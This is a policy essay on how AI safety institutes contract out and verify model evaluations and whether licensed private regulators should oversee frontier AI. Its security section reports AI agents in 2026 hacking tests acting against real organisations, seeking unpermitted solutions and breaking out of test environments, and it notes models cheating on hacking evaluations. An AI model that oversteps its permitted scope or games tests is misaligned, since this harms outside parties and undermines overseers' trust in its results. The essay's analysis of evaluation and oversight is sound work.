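Assigning evaluators at random stops developers from pressing for a friendly one, and stops evaluators from competing to seem friendly. CAISI could try this quite easily in biology and chemistry, where NIST already has agreements with five suppliers, if the purchasing rules allow random selection. However, the best-qualified team often won't be chosen. An institute can reduce this problem by selecting only among suppliers that are competent for the task and have no serious conflicts of interest, but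 if only two qualify, each developer has an even chance of getting the one it prefers.

**A right to publish** protects the findings once a test is over. METR's terms set a useful minimum because they always let the evaluator disclose that a company removed something and whether it mattered. An institute could also insist on reading the full version and have a referee with security clearance settle disputes over redactions. Unlike the other safeguards, a right to publish does not shrink the pool of evaluators, but it may reduce their access, because a developer that shares data voluntarily can respond to stronger publication rights by sharing less. Anthropic opened its internal records to METR under an agreement that let Anthropic redact anything not already public, and it might have refused access under stricter terms. The EU AI Office can ask for more, because a provider that refuses access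 for a formal evaluation risks a fine.

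## Checking bought work and avoiding dependence on suppliers

Even evaluators with no conflict of interest make mistakes, so an institute has to check their work before accepting it. Engineers in the Gujarat trial did a similar check by repeating some of the auditors' measurements.

### Accepting an evaluation

Suppose a supplier delivers 200 hacking tasks and reports that a new model solved 120 of them. The institute first reruns a sample of 40 tasks, using the supplier's code and the same version of the model. If the supplier reported 24 successes on that sample and the institute gets 22, it has no reason to worry, because AI models do not always give the same answer twice. If it gets 12, the supplier may have used a tool, prompt or model version that it did not write down. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives another reason to repeat runs: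 a model with a good benchmark score can still be unreliable in real use.

Next, somebody regrades a random sample of 60 answers without seeing the supplier's marks. If the supplier misgraded 5 per cent of answers, the chance that all 60 have the right mark is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so the recheck has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error. With only 200 answers in total, that chance rises to about 97 per cent, because the institute never draws the same answer twice.

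Rechecking 60 answers at 15 minutes each takes two working days and costs about £3,000 at the consultancy rate in the earlier cost example. This is worth paying for because ten wrong marks in the model's favour would raise its score by five points. But finding no errors in the sample does not prove that the grading is perfect. If the supplier misgraded 1 per cent of answers in a very large test, a recheck of 60 would find none of the errors more than half the time.

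The person regrading also has to read how the model reached its answer. AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a model may have produced the right answer without using the skill the task was meant to measure.

The human baseline needs the same scrutiny. The institute should ask for each participant's results, how the supplier recruited them and how long they had. If experts had two hours for a task and the model could make dozens of attempts, the comparison favours the model. Having a staff member try a few tasks also helps, since this may reveal that one is impossible.

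A second team tries to beat the supplier's reported score to find out whether the supplier drew out the model's full ability. One simple way is to let the model use more computing power. AISI and Irregular found that recent models solve more hacking tasks when they can use more tokens. The team can keep doubling the token limit until the score stops rising. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive." A supplier that pays for computing out of a fixed fee has a reason to stop early, so the institute may do better to pay for the computing separately.

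Leaked questions cause the opposite error, a score that is too high. To check for leaks, the institute can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. It can also write 50 new tasks of similar difficulty and compare the scores. If the model solves 60 per cent of the supplier's tasks but only 45 per cent of the new ones, the gap is about 1.9 times its standard error. That is suspicious but just below the usual threshold of two, so the institute would want to write more tasks before accusing anyone.

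Finally, the institute records what the result does not establish. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a successful test sets a lower bound on a model's ability, and that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. The supplier's result would show that the model can solve at least 120 of these tasks, but not that it is unable to solve the other 80, or that it could break into a company whose security staff were watching.

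### How certain a score of 60 per cent is

If the 200 tasks are independent, the standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends about twice that, or 7 points, in each direction, so the model's true success rate on tasks of this kind probably lies between 53 and 67 per cent.

Tasks are independent if success on one does not make success on another more or less likely, given the model's overall success rate. They are not independent when several use the same computer system, because a model that can handle the system will tend to solve all of them. Independence also fails when an evaluator runs each task several times and counts every attempt as a separate task.

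*New Report*, NIST's announcement of its guidance AI 800-3, helps with interpreting a model's repeated attempts at the same questions. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. It also separates variation in a model's performance across questions from variation in its answers to the same question.

Suppose the supplier's 200 results came from 40 tasks, each attempted five times. The variance of a single result is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. If 0.16 of this comes from differences between tasks and 0.08 from differences between attempts at the same task, the right standard error depends on what the institute wants to know.

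| Question | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model do on these 40 tasks? | √(0.08/200) = 2.0 points | 56% to 64% |
| How well would it do on other tasks of this kind? | √(0.16/40 + 0.08/200) = 6.6 points | 47% to 73% |
| The supplier's calculation, which assumes 200 independent tasks | √(0.24/200) = 3.5 points | 53% to 67% |

The supplier's interval is too wide for the first question and much too narrow for the second. If the institute had decided to warn ministers about any model that could solve more than half of such tasks, the supplier's calculation would put this model clearly above the threshold, while the correct one would leave some doubt. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) similarly argues that uncertainty is essential information when deciding whether a model meets a standard, and that dependent data make the problem worse.

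Making 20 attempts at each of the same 40 tasks would reduce the standard error for the second question only from 6.6 to 6.4 points. An institute that wants to measure a model's general ability should spend its money on more tasks.

NIST recommends a type of statistical model that can estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It tried the method on 22 AI models and three public tests. In one test, a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. An institute should therefore not rely on a supplier's label of "expert level". Unusual difficulty estimates can also point to faulty questions, such as an easy one that every model fails because the answer key is wrong.

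### How Inspect makes tests repeatable

All these checks are easier if the supplier delivers a test that the institute can run for itself. Inspect, which AISI made open source in April 2024, gives evaluators a common way to write one. An Inspect test has three main parts:

- a dataset of questions or tasks, usually with the correct answers
- a solver, which controls how the model works on them, including its instructions and tools
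- a scorer, which grades the results.

An institute can change one part of a supplier's evaluation and keep the others. It can check elicitation by writing a better solver for the supplier's tasks, and check the grading by applying its own scorer to the saved answers, without paying to run the model again. Inspect also logs each run, including the model's messages, its tool use and the settings, so a second evaluator can see what the first one did.

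METR moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, which Apollo Research and CAISI also use. AISI has published dozens of ready-made tests in the Inspect Evals collection, as well as tools for analysing the logs. Inspect's wide use makes suppliers easier to replace, because a new contractor can probably read and run the old one's tests. An institute could require every contractor to deliver working Inspect code and complete logs before the final payment.

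Inspect makes a test easier to repeat, but the test can still measure the wrong skill. The institute also cannot repeat a supplier's test exactly once the developer withdraws the version of the model that the supplier used. A fault in Inspect could affect several evaluators at once.

### Security duties and the 2026 testing incident

A dangerous test can also do harm while it is running. In July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's hacking tests acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but said the margin was narrow in several cases.

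To measure the models' full ability, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. This was its normal practice in hacking tests at the time, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard there. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted that it was too slow to revisit that judgement.

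The agents' actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff stopped the test within about an hour, but nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. Mistakes in the task instructions also led agents in some runs to conclude that no permitted solution existed, which may have encouraged them to look for ones that weren't permitted. Checking that every task has a solution is therefore a safety measure as well as a quality check.

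AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests and the systems that run them, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. The need for such controls is growing. On 2 December, Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network even though AISI had not planted a route for an attacker.

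AISI ran the July test in its own research environment, and its account names no contractor. The incident therefore shows that keeping a test in-house does not make it safe, and it is not evidence against outsourcing. But a contractor had a similar problem at about the same time. Irregular, which has worked for AISI, was running hacking tests on OpenAI's models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular had set up the environment incorrectly, and a model attacked a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

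Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests. A single evaluation partner built all of the tests, and they contained the same kind of mistake. That partner may also have been Irregular, which told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the earliest known case, which dates from January 2026. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records to share with METR. By comparison, AISI took three days to notice its own incident.

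These cases are too few to show whether contractors or institutes run safer tests, but they do show that a customer cannot assume its supplier will notice a problem. In this case, a simple check might have helped. Before starting the agents, somebody could have tried to open an ordinary web page from inside the test environment.

An institute can pay a contractor to build and monitor secure systems, but its own officials must decide whether a test is worth the risk, whether the test may use the internet, and who may handle a model that has no safeguards. The developer entrusted that model to the institute, so the institute cannot simply pass it to a contractor. Officials also need the power to stop a contractor's test at any moment, and they must warn anyone the test affects.

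The contract can support this by requiring the supplier to report incidents immediately and to send complete logs soon after each run. OpenAI's announced review of its arrangements with outside testers covers similar matters, including isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. AISI (2026) concluded in its later investigation that the test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, so a supplier's assurance that a model usually behaves well is not enough.

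### Signs of dependence on a supplier

An institute can make these checks and decisions only while its staff understand the work. One warning sign is repeated direct awards to the same supplier. Another is an urgent extension, which suggests the institute cannot manage without the supplier even for a few weeks.

DSIT's dealings with Avella Security, a small London firm, show both signs. In June 2026 the department gave Avella a short-term contract to continue providing security and programme support for AISI. DSIT justified the award by citing a need for "immediate continuity of delivery". It published the first notice on 16 June, six weeks before AISI discovered the incident in its hacking test, so the incident cannot explain the urgency.

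The department had hired the firm before. In October 2025, DSIT gave Avella a three-month direct award of £98,736 to pass on its cybersecurity expertise to a permanent employee (DSIT, 2025). What appears to be the same contract later grew by two-thirds, to £164,560. In Stotles' *Service of a cyber security expert (Amended)*, the legal ground for keeping the supplier is that a change would cause disproportionate technical difficulties. DSIT published this notice about eight months after the award and blamed the delay on an administrative oversight. Contracts Finder lists another award to Avella, of £47,300, for a year from July 2026. These other contracts may have been for different parts of the department.

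The Avella awards are a sign of dependence, but they do not prove that AISI or DSIT has failed. An informed buyer that wants to need a contractor less should pay it to train a permanent employee. The department may also have been waiting for a new recruit or for approval of a longer contract. DSIT's published sums are very small compared with AISI's budget. It would be more worrying if the trained employee could not take over the work, or if DSIT kept extending the arrangement without inviting other firms to compete.

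The most serious sign of dependence is that staff can no longer judge what they buy, and this does not show up in contract notices. An institute could test itself once a year by asking its own staff to reproduce the result of a supplier's evaluation without the supplier's help. If they cannot, the institute needs to hire or train people before it renews the contract. This test might be particularly useful for CAISI, which was not recruiting in September 2026.

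Contract terms can make it easier to leave a supplier. For example, a DSIT order form on Contracts Finder includes sections on security, business continuity and exit management, which covers handing over the work when a contract ends.

### What went wrong with Boeing's certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a well-documented example of a regulator that lost its grasp of work it had delegated. It lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the checking of new designs against its safety rules. Around the time the Boeing 737 MAX was certified, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, supervised by an FAA office of about 45 staff.

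Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. A 2019 review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's proposals for certifying it. The reviewers also doubted that the FAA office involved had enough specialists.

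Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. An AI institute could make a similar mistake if a developer altered a model after the evaluation and told only the team that handles access.

A House committee investigation completed in 2020 found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. How much technical knowledge the agency had was therefore only part of the problem, since managers could ignore it. The investigation also described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who did certification work reported potential undue pressure.

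The comparison with AI institutes is imperfect because Boeing's employees were checking their own company's product, while an institute normally pays an outside evaluator to test someone else's. An institute that relied on a developer's own test results would be much closer to the FAA's position. But no matter who does the testing, an institute can lose its technical understanding in the same way if its staff spend years reading summaries and never run a test themselves.

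Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who do delegated work and assign them advisers from its own staff. The agency may not delegate decisions about certain critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law also provides penalties for managers who interfere with these employees, and it authorised money for the FAA to recruit more specialists.

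In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. An AI institute could likewise run every second evaluation in a series itself, which would keep its staff in practice and give them results to compare with the supplier's.

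## Does this mix weaken or strengthen the case for licensed private regulators?

Boeing employees checked the 737 MAX, a plane their own company built. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) treat the case as a warning about weak government oversight, but they still want licensed private organisations, independent of the AI companies, to do most of the day-to-day regulation of AI.

Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that a licensed private regulator would oversee. They released the first version of their proposal in 2019, before any government had an AI institute.

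### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark start from two problems. The first is that officials find it hard to turn a broad aim, such as stopping AI from helping terrorists, into technical requirements for systems that keep changing. The second is that governments therefore tend to leave the details to industry standards bodies, where engineers who aren't accountable to voters make value judgments. For example, a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization lists statistical measures of bias, although judges and juries normally decide what counts as discrimination.

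The proposed system has five steps:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants, either as numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as general principles.
2. Private organisations apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve those outcomes.
3. The government requires AI companies to hire a licensed regulator. Each company can choose its regulator and later switch to another.
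4. The regulator sets requirements, monitors the company and may impose fines, using powers that come partly from its contract and partly from the government.
5. The government audits the regulators' results and can restrict, suspend or revoke a licence.

The regulators compete on price and efficiency. All of them must achieve the same outcomes, which is meant to keep them from competing on leniency, but this works only if the government notices when one falls short.

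For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set a deadline for developers of advanced models to hire a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose work justifies "high confidence" that attackers cannot use a model to help them make dangerous toxins. At first the panel would have to judge what counts as high confidence, but it could add more precise measures as the science improved.

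A private regulator could also hold licences from several countries, each of which would set its own required outcomes. An AI company might then deal with one regulator instead of a dozen governments, and a small country could benefit from methods that regulators had developed for larger ones.

### Who does what under each system

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, is the most detailed attempt to write this idea into American law. It calls the private bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). The table compares the July text with Hadfield and Clark's proposal and the institutes' mixed model.

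| | Mixed model | Hadfield and Clark | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The institute | The AI company, from the licensed regulators | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | Mostly taxpayers | The AI company | The developer |
| Who sets the test? | The institute, often with a contractor's help | The private regulator, to meet the government's outcomes | The IVO, under a plan that the Commerce Department approves |
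| Who decides what happens next? | The developer or, in the EU, the Commission | The private regulator, within its licence | The developer, unless the commerce secretary issues an emergency order |
| Who answers for a mistake? | Ministers and officials, who can drop the contractor | The regulator, which can lose its licence, and the government that licensed it | The IVO, which can lose its licence but is immune from most lawsuits |

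Hadfield and Clark would give a private body more power than any of the institutes gives its contractors. Their regulator could order an AI company to change a product and fine it for refusing. Under the July bill, an IVO can only recommend changes. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about them, and the IVO then gives its opinion of the response. This part of the bill fines developers up to $1 million a day if they fail to hire an IVO, deny it access or misreport its findings, but not if they reject its advice.

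Under the July bill, an IVO that finds an imminent risk of catastrophe must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can then suspend the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, credited the bill for this power but objected that developers would still make the first decision about whether to release a dangerous model.

The bill also leaves IVOs to decide how much benefit justifies a risk of catastrophe, which is the kind of choice Hadfield and Clark want governments to make. An IVO must judge whether a developer has reduced that risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The Commerce Department could narrow the question through its rules, but the bill does not require it to set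 a numerical limit.

Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But this protection is so broad that a careless IVO would risk little beyond losing its licence.

### Where the bills stand

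No federal IVO law exists. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill's lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer ones. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

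| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Developers need government approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |

State legislators have gone further than Congress with independent verification organizations (IVOs), as AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general, but it failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

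Connecticut is the only one of these states with an IVO law in force. Its pilot, enacted in spring 2026, allows the state's consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would help a company in court but not fully protect it. The pilot is too new to have results to compare with the institutes' contracts.

Fathom, a non-profit that wrote model legislation for IVOs, describes a voluntary system in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Companies opt in to earn a trusted certificate and clearer legal treatment. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, describes an Ohio bill that works this way. If a company submits to verification, a court would presume that it took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, so he and Hadfield advocate the model as well as analyze it.

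Opting in suits cautious companies best, since a developer that expects to fail verification can stay out and accept the risk of being sued. Hadfield and Clark's version and the July FRONTIER Act avoid this problem by making verification compulsory. The bill, however, requires it only of developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

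### Can governments hire or buy the expertise?

The expertise gap supports licensed private regulators only if four claims are true:

1. A government cannot hire enough experts to regulate AI itself.
2. It cannot buy their help and keep its authority.
3. Private regulators can attract the experts whom the government cannot.
4. Supervising private regulators takes less expertise than regulating AI companies directly.

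Britain's experience counts against the claim about hiring, since AISI has more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies. The American centre has struggled, but largely because it has a small budget, an insecure position and no permanent head. A government that will not fund a competent institute may not fund competent supervision of private regulators either. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model cannot make up for a lack of political will.

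AISI's success has limits. It lost several of its alignment researchers in 2026, and it still has to buy specialised knowledge of viruses and chemicals. It also doesn't track every internal model at every major developer, as a full regulator might need to.

Hadfield and Clark argue that public employees lack the incentives and support to invent new regulatory technology, such as software that automatically monitors a company's AI systems. This argument would hold even if governments could hire all the engineers they wanted. In Hart and colleagues' model of contracting, public employees also get little reward for new ideas.

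AISI gave away its testing software, Inspect, which helped it spread and made evaluators' work easier to compare. A private regulator would have had a reason to keep such a tool to itself, because better software could win it customers from rivals. Markets may still produce more inventions overall, but Inspect is a good counterexample for shared testing tools.

The British record suggests that governments can buy expertise without losing authority. AISI has bought outside tests while its own staff kept control of the research. One contract drew 18 bidders, so AISI could probably have replaced the winner.

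But AISI and CAISI give advice, so neither has much authority to lose. The EU AI Office is a better test of the claim, because its contractors' work could contribute to a fine. The Commission legally keeps the decision on any fine, but no case has yet tested whether officials can defend a contractor's finding against a determined company. The FAA also kept its legal authority over Boeing, but still failed to understand an important part of the aircraft.

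### Would private regulators do better?

Private organisations such as METR and Resolution can attract experts. Hadfield and Clark expect a licensing law to bring in much more money, because investors would know that AI companies had to buy the service.

Many of the likely applicants already work for governments, though. SecureBio, Deloitte and Irregular have all sold evaluations to AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office. Licensing them would not increase the number of virologists in the first year. It might draw more people into the field later if the pay were good, but large public contracts would do that too.

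Independence rules would shrink the pool further. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could license an IVO only after finding it independent of the AI industry, where many of the best evaluators gained their skills. METR would have to drop its policy of taking no money from AI companies to accept a developer's fee.

Donations can also create ties. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute to promote independent audits. Fortune (2026) reports that the institute has received money from Fathom and from current and former employees of leading AI companies. Brundage thinks these donors want more accountability and know where the problems are. He may well be right, but the public cannot easily tell helpful donors from ones who want influence.

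Private bodies also have trouble keeping up with AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) calls IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A private body can hire and buy more quickly than a government department, but neither can use evaluation methods that have not been developed yet. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a better case for flexibility. He argues that legislators who license IVOs do not have to write technical standards into the law, where they would soon go out of date. However, a law could also leave those standards to a public institute.

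The claim about supervision is the hardest to defend for advanced AI. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. This is plausible for AI in hiring or banking. But the FRONTIER Act covers only a "handful of companies", according to a sponsor quoted by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. If five developers each hire one regulator, at most two regulators can have more than one client. The government would then supervise two organisations instead of five, and a regulator with two clients would lose perhaps half its income if one left.

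Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their proposed market for private regulators may fail where only two or three companies make a type of AI. Regulators could find more clients abroad or in other industries, and the government could limit any one regulator's share of the market. Neither would help much if the same few companies dominated worldwide.

Catastrophes are also too rare to show which regulators are doing a good job. A government can count the accidents of self-driving cars and see within months whether one regulator's clients crash more often. But suppose a careless AI regulator has three clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, ten times what the government considers acceptable. The chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in five years is 0.99¹⁵, or about 86 per cent, so the regulator would probably keep a perfect record.

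The government cannot wait for the results, so it has to judge the regulator's methods. Under the July bill, the official in charge must decide whether every element of an IVO's plan is adequate and whether new technology has made the IVO's methods obsolete. Someone who could not run a good evaluation would struggle to answer either question.

Supervision may still need fewer people than direct regulation. If direct regulation took 100 evaluators, a supervisor that repeated a fifth of the work might need only 20, plus some licensing staff. But those 20 would need the same skills as the 100, so supervision mainly saves the government money and recruitment effort. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that their model would reduce the problem of recruiting technical experts into government but not remove it.

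### The case that the institutes weaken the argument

The institutes show that a state can use outside experts without giving them the power to decide. Anyone who says that governments must license private regulators because expertise is scarce has to explain why contracts, grants and agreements are not enough.

A government also needs something like an AI institute before it can license private regulators competently. Once it has paid for one, those regulators have to offer more than expertise to justify the extra layer.

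Supporters of licensing can reply that testing models is a small part of regulating companies. AISI mostly examines what a model can do. Under the July bill, an IVO would continuously monitor a developer's safety policies, management and internal use of models, with access to unredacted records, and would report at least every six months. No institute has shown that it can do this for several companies at once.

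METR's study of Anthropic took about 0.53 staff-years to examine one question at one company. As a rough guide, a regulator answering ten such questions twice a year at each of five companies would need about 53 full-time staff. At the £200,000 per specialist in the earlier cost example, they would cost nearly £11 million a year.

The reply is therefore right that full oversight is a much bigger job than the institutes do now, but it does not show that the job is too big for a government. Fifty-three specialists would equal about half of AISI's current technical staff but cost less than a fifth of its average annual budget. The estimate leaves out management, computing and legal disputes, so the true cost might be two or three times higher, but a large country could still afford that.

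### The case that they strengthen it

The institutes' contracts may also be evidence that governments already depend on private evaluators. Officials buy from them because government lacks the knowledge. If private organisations will do much of the work anyway, a licence would at least require them to declare their interests, meet a published standard and face a penalty for bad work, none of which DSIT's contract notices require.

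Public budgets are also much smaller than the industry's. A developer large enough to need an IVO under the July bill has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, or about $3.3 billion a year. AISI's budget averages £60 million a year, which is about $80 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project. That is 2.4 per cent of that minimum yearly spending by one company. Private regulators could charge the companies directly, without waiting for a finance ministry to approve funding.

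Finally, the institutes can lose their access. AISI lost early access to American models for several weeks in 2026, and METR tested one of the models that AISI missed. If a law forced companies to open their records to a licensed regulator, the regulator's access would not depend on goodwill in the same way.

These are good reasons for change, but a government could act on each of them without private regulators. It could write declarations of interest and quality standards into its own contracts. It could charge developers a fee. If five developers each paid 1 per cent of $3.3 billion, they would raise about $167 million a year, twice AISI's budget. It could also give its institute the legal right to examine models, as the EU has done for the AI Office.

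Being private would not have protected access either. METR could test Anthropic's model because the company allowed it to. If the White House had asked an American private regulator to keep its findings from Britain for a month, the regulator might well have agreed, especially if the US government had licensed it.

The political argument for private regulators is harder to answer. CAISI's funding, leadership and instructions can change with each administration, and officials who answer to the White House may find it hard to publish results it dislikes. A private regulator with several clients and licences in several countries would have more protection. But a hostile administration could threaten its licence, so without secure rights of appeal it would not be much more independent than a civil servant.

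### What depends on expertise and what does not

Much of the disagreement is really about money, legal power or independence.

| Problem | Would licensing private regulators solve it? | What else could solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people understand the science | Slowly, if higher pay attracts newcomers | Grants, training and larger public contracts |
| The public budget is too small | Yes, because AI companies pay | A compulsory fee that funds a public institute |
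| Developers can refuse access | Only if the law makes hiring a regulator and opening records compulsory | A legal right of access for the institute |
| Evaluators depend on the companies they check | No, it may make this worse if companies choose and pay them | A public body that chooses and pays the evaluator |
| Officials face political pressure | Partly | Fixed terms for officials and a duty to publish |

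A lack of expertise is the main obstacle only in the first row. It is a serious problem in biology, where AISI has had few bidders, but licensing does not train people. Licensing's clearest advantage is in funding, since legislators may find it easier to make companies buy a service than to raise a tax and spend it. This political advantage could matter a great deal in the United States, where Congress gives the AI centre about $10 million a year.

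### Institutes and licensed regulators working together

A government does not have to choose between the two. Hadfield and Freedman name four things that only a government can do:

- make the choices of value, such as how much risk to accept in return for innovation
- set minimum requirements that apply to every company
- decide who is legally responsible for harm
- license private overseers and take their licences away.

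They would leave IVOs to design and run tests. Their precedents include the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission.

The institutes' record suggests that government should also keep testing models itself, as a fifth public function. An institute that ran some evaluations would know whether an IVO's methods were any good. It could write a private set of test questions, use them on a few models each year and compare its results with the IVOs'. The private regulators would do the continuous work inside companies, which needs more people.

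The July FRONTIER Act already has some of what is needed. Panels of experts would advise on granting and revoking licences, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were. Officials could also order an extra assessment from an IVO, or require the developer to obtain one, to reproduce an IVO's findings. But in a market with two or three IVOs, a public team would be a more convincing check.

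Such a team would have to repeat a lot of work. Suppose three IVOs carry out 36 evaluations a year, and one IVO does four of its evaluations badly. If the institute repeats 6 of the 36 at random, it has a 53 per cent chance of picking at least one of the bad ones. If it repeats 12, the chance rises to 82 per cent. It also has to notice the fault, which again takes people who are good at elicitation.

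This arrangement has its own risks. If every IVO used the institute's questions, they would repeat its mistakes, so the IVOs should write most of their own. The institute and the IVOs would also compete for the same staff, and the IVOs could probably pay more. An organisation that wrote questions for the institute should not also be an IVO accountable to it on the same subject, which could exclude SecureBio or Deloitte from one of the two roles.

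It is still the most sensible version of licensing, because it addresses the weakness in the claim about supervision. It also makes the case for private regulators depend on a strong public institute. If the American government licensed IVOs while CAISI could not recruit, it would repeat the FAA's mistake.

### Who should choose the referee?

In an essay published by AI Frontiers, the research organisation LawAI objects to letting AI developers choose and pay the IVOs that certify them, because a strict IVO may lose customers to a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark reply that a strict regulator can report its lenient rivals, and that the government can revoke a licence. Both safeguards help, but the Gujarat trial found widespread false reporting by auditors whom factories chose and paid, even though those auditors also answered to a government regulator.

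LawAI would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. The insurer has to pay if the developer causes harm, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous the models are. Suppose that weak safeguards give a developer a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, and that better ones reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair annual premium would fall from $5 million to $1 million. A developer could still look for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk, unlike an IVO with immunity from lawsuits.

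But nobody knows those probabilities. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that insurers lack the loss data they need to set prices. It recommends a national database of AI incidents, a federal guarantee for catastrophic losses and licensed IVOs. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price the risk until the law makes clear who is liable.

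Insurance is also least effective against the worst disasters. An insurer with $10 billion has no more to lose from a $500 billion catastrophe than from a $10 billion one, and a federal guarantee would reduce its share of the loss further. Compulsory insurance would probably do more against ordinary cyberattacks and fraud than against engineered pandemics. Insurers would also need evaluators to inspect the models, so they would draw on the same small group of experts as everyone else.

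The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) deals with the conflict of interest more directly. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, assign them to audits and fund them with industry fees. This comes closest to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

The federation favours private auditors because it thinks technical judgements need some distance from politics, and its case has little to do with a shortage of experts in government. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would itself be under government oversight, and a political appointee who controlled the assignments could favour friendly auditors. Random assignment among qualified auditors would make that harder.

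The industry fee is opt-in, which is a weakness if a developer can avoid scrutiny by not paying. A compulsory fee would make the proposal stronger, but it would also remove part of what Hadfield and Clark want from a market, because a regulator that cannot win customers has less reason to invent cheaper methods. For the most dangerous models, an honest result seems more important than that incentive. Letting companies choose their regulator makes more sense for AI in ordinary business, where there are many companies and officials can measure the outcomes.

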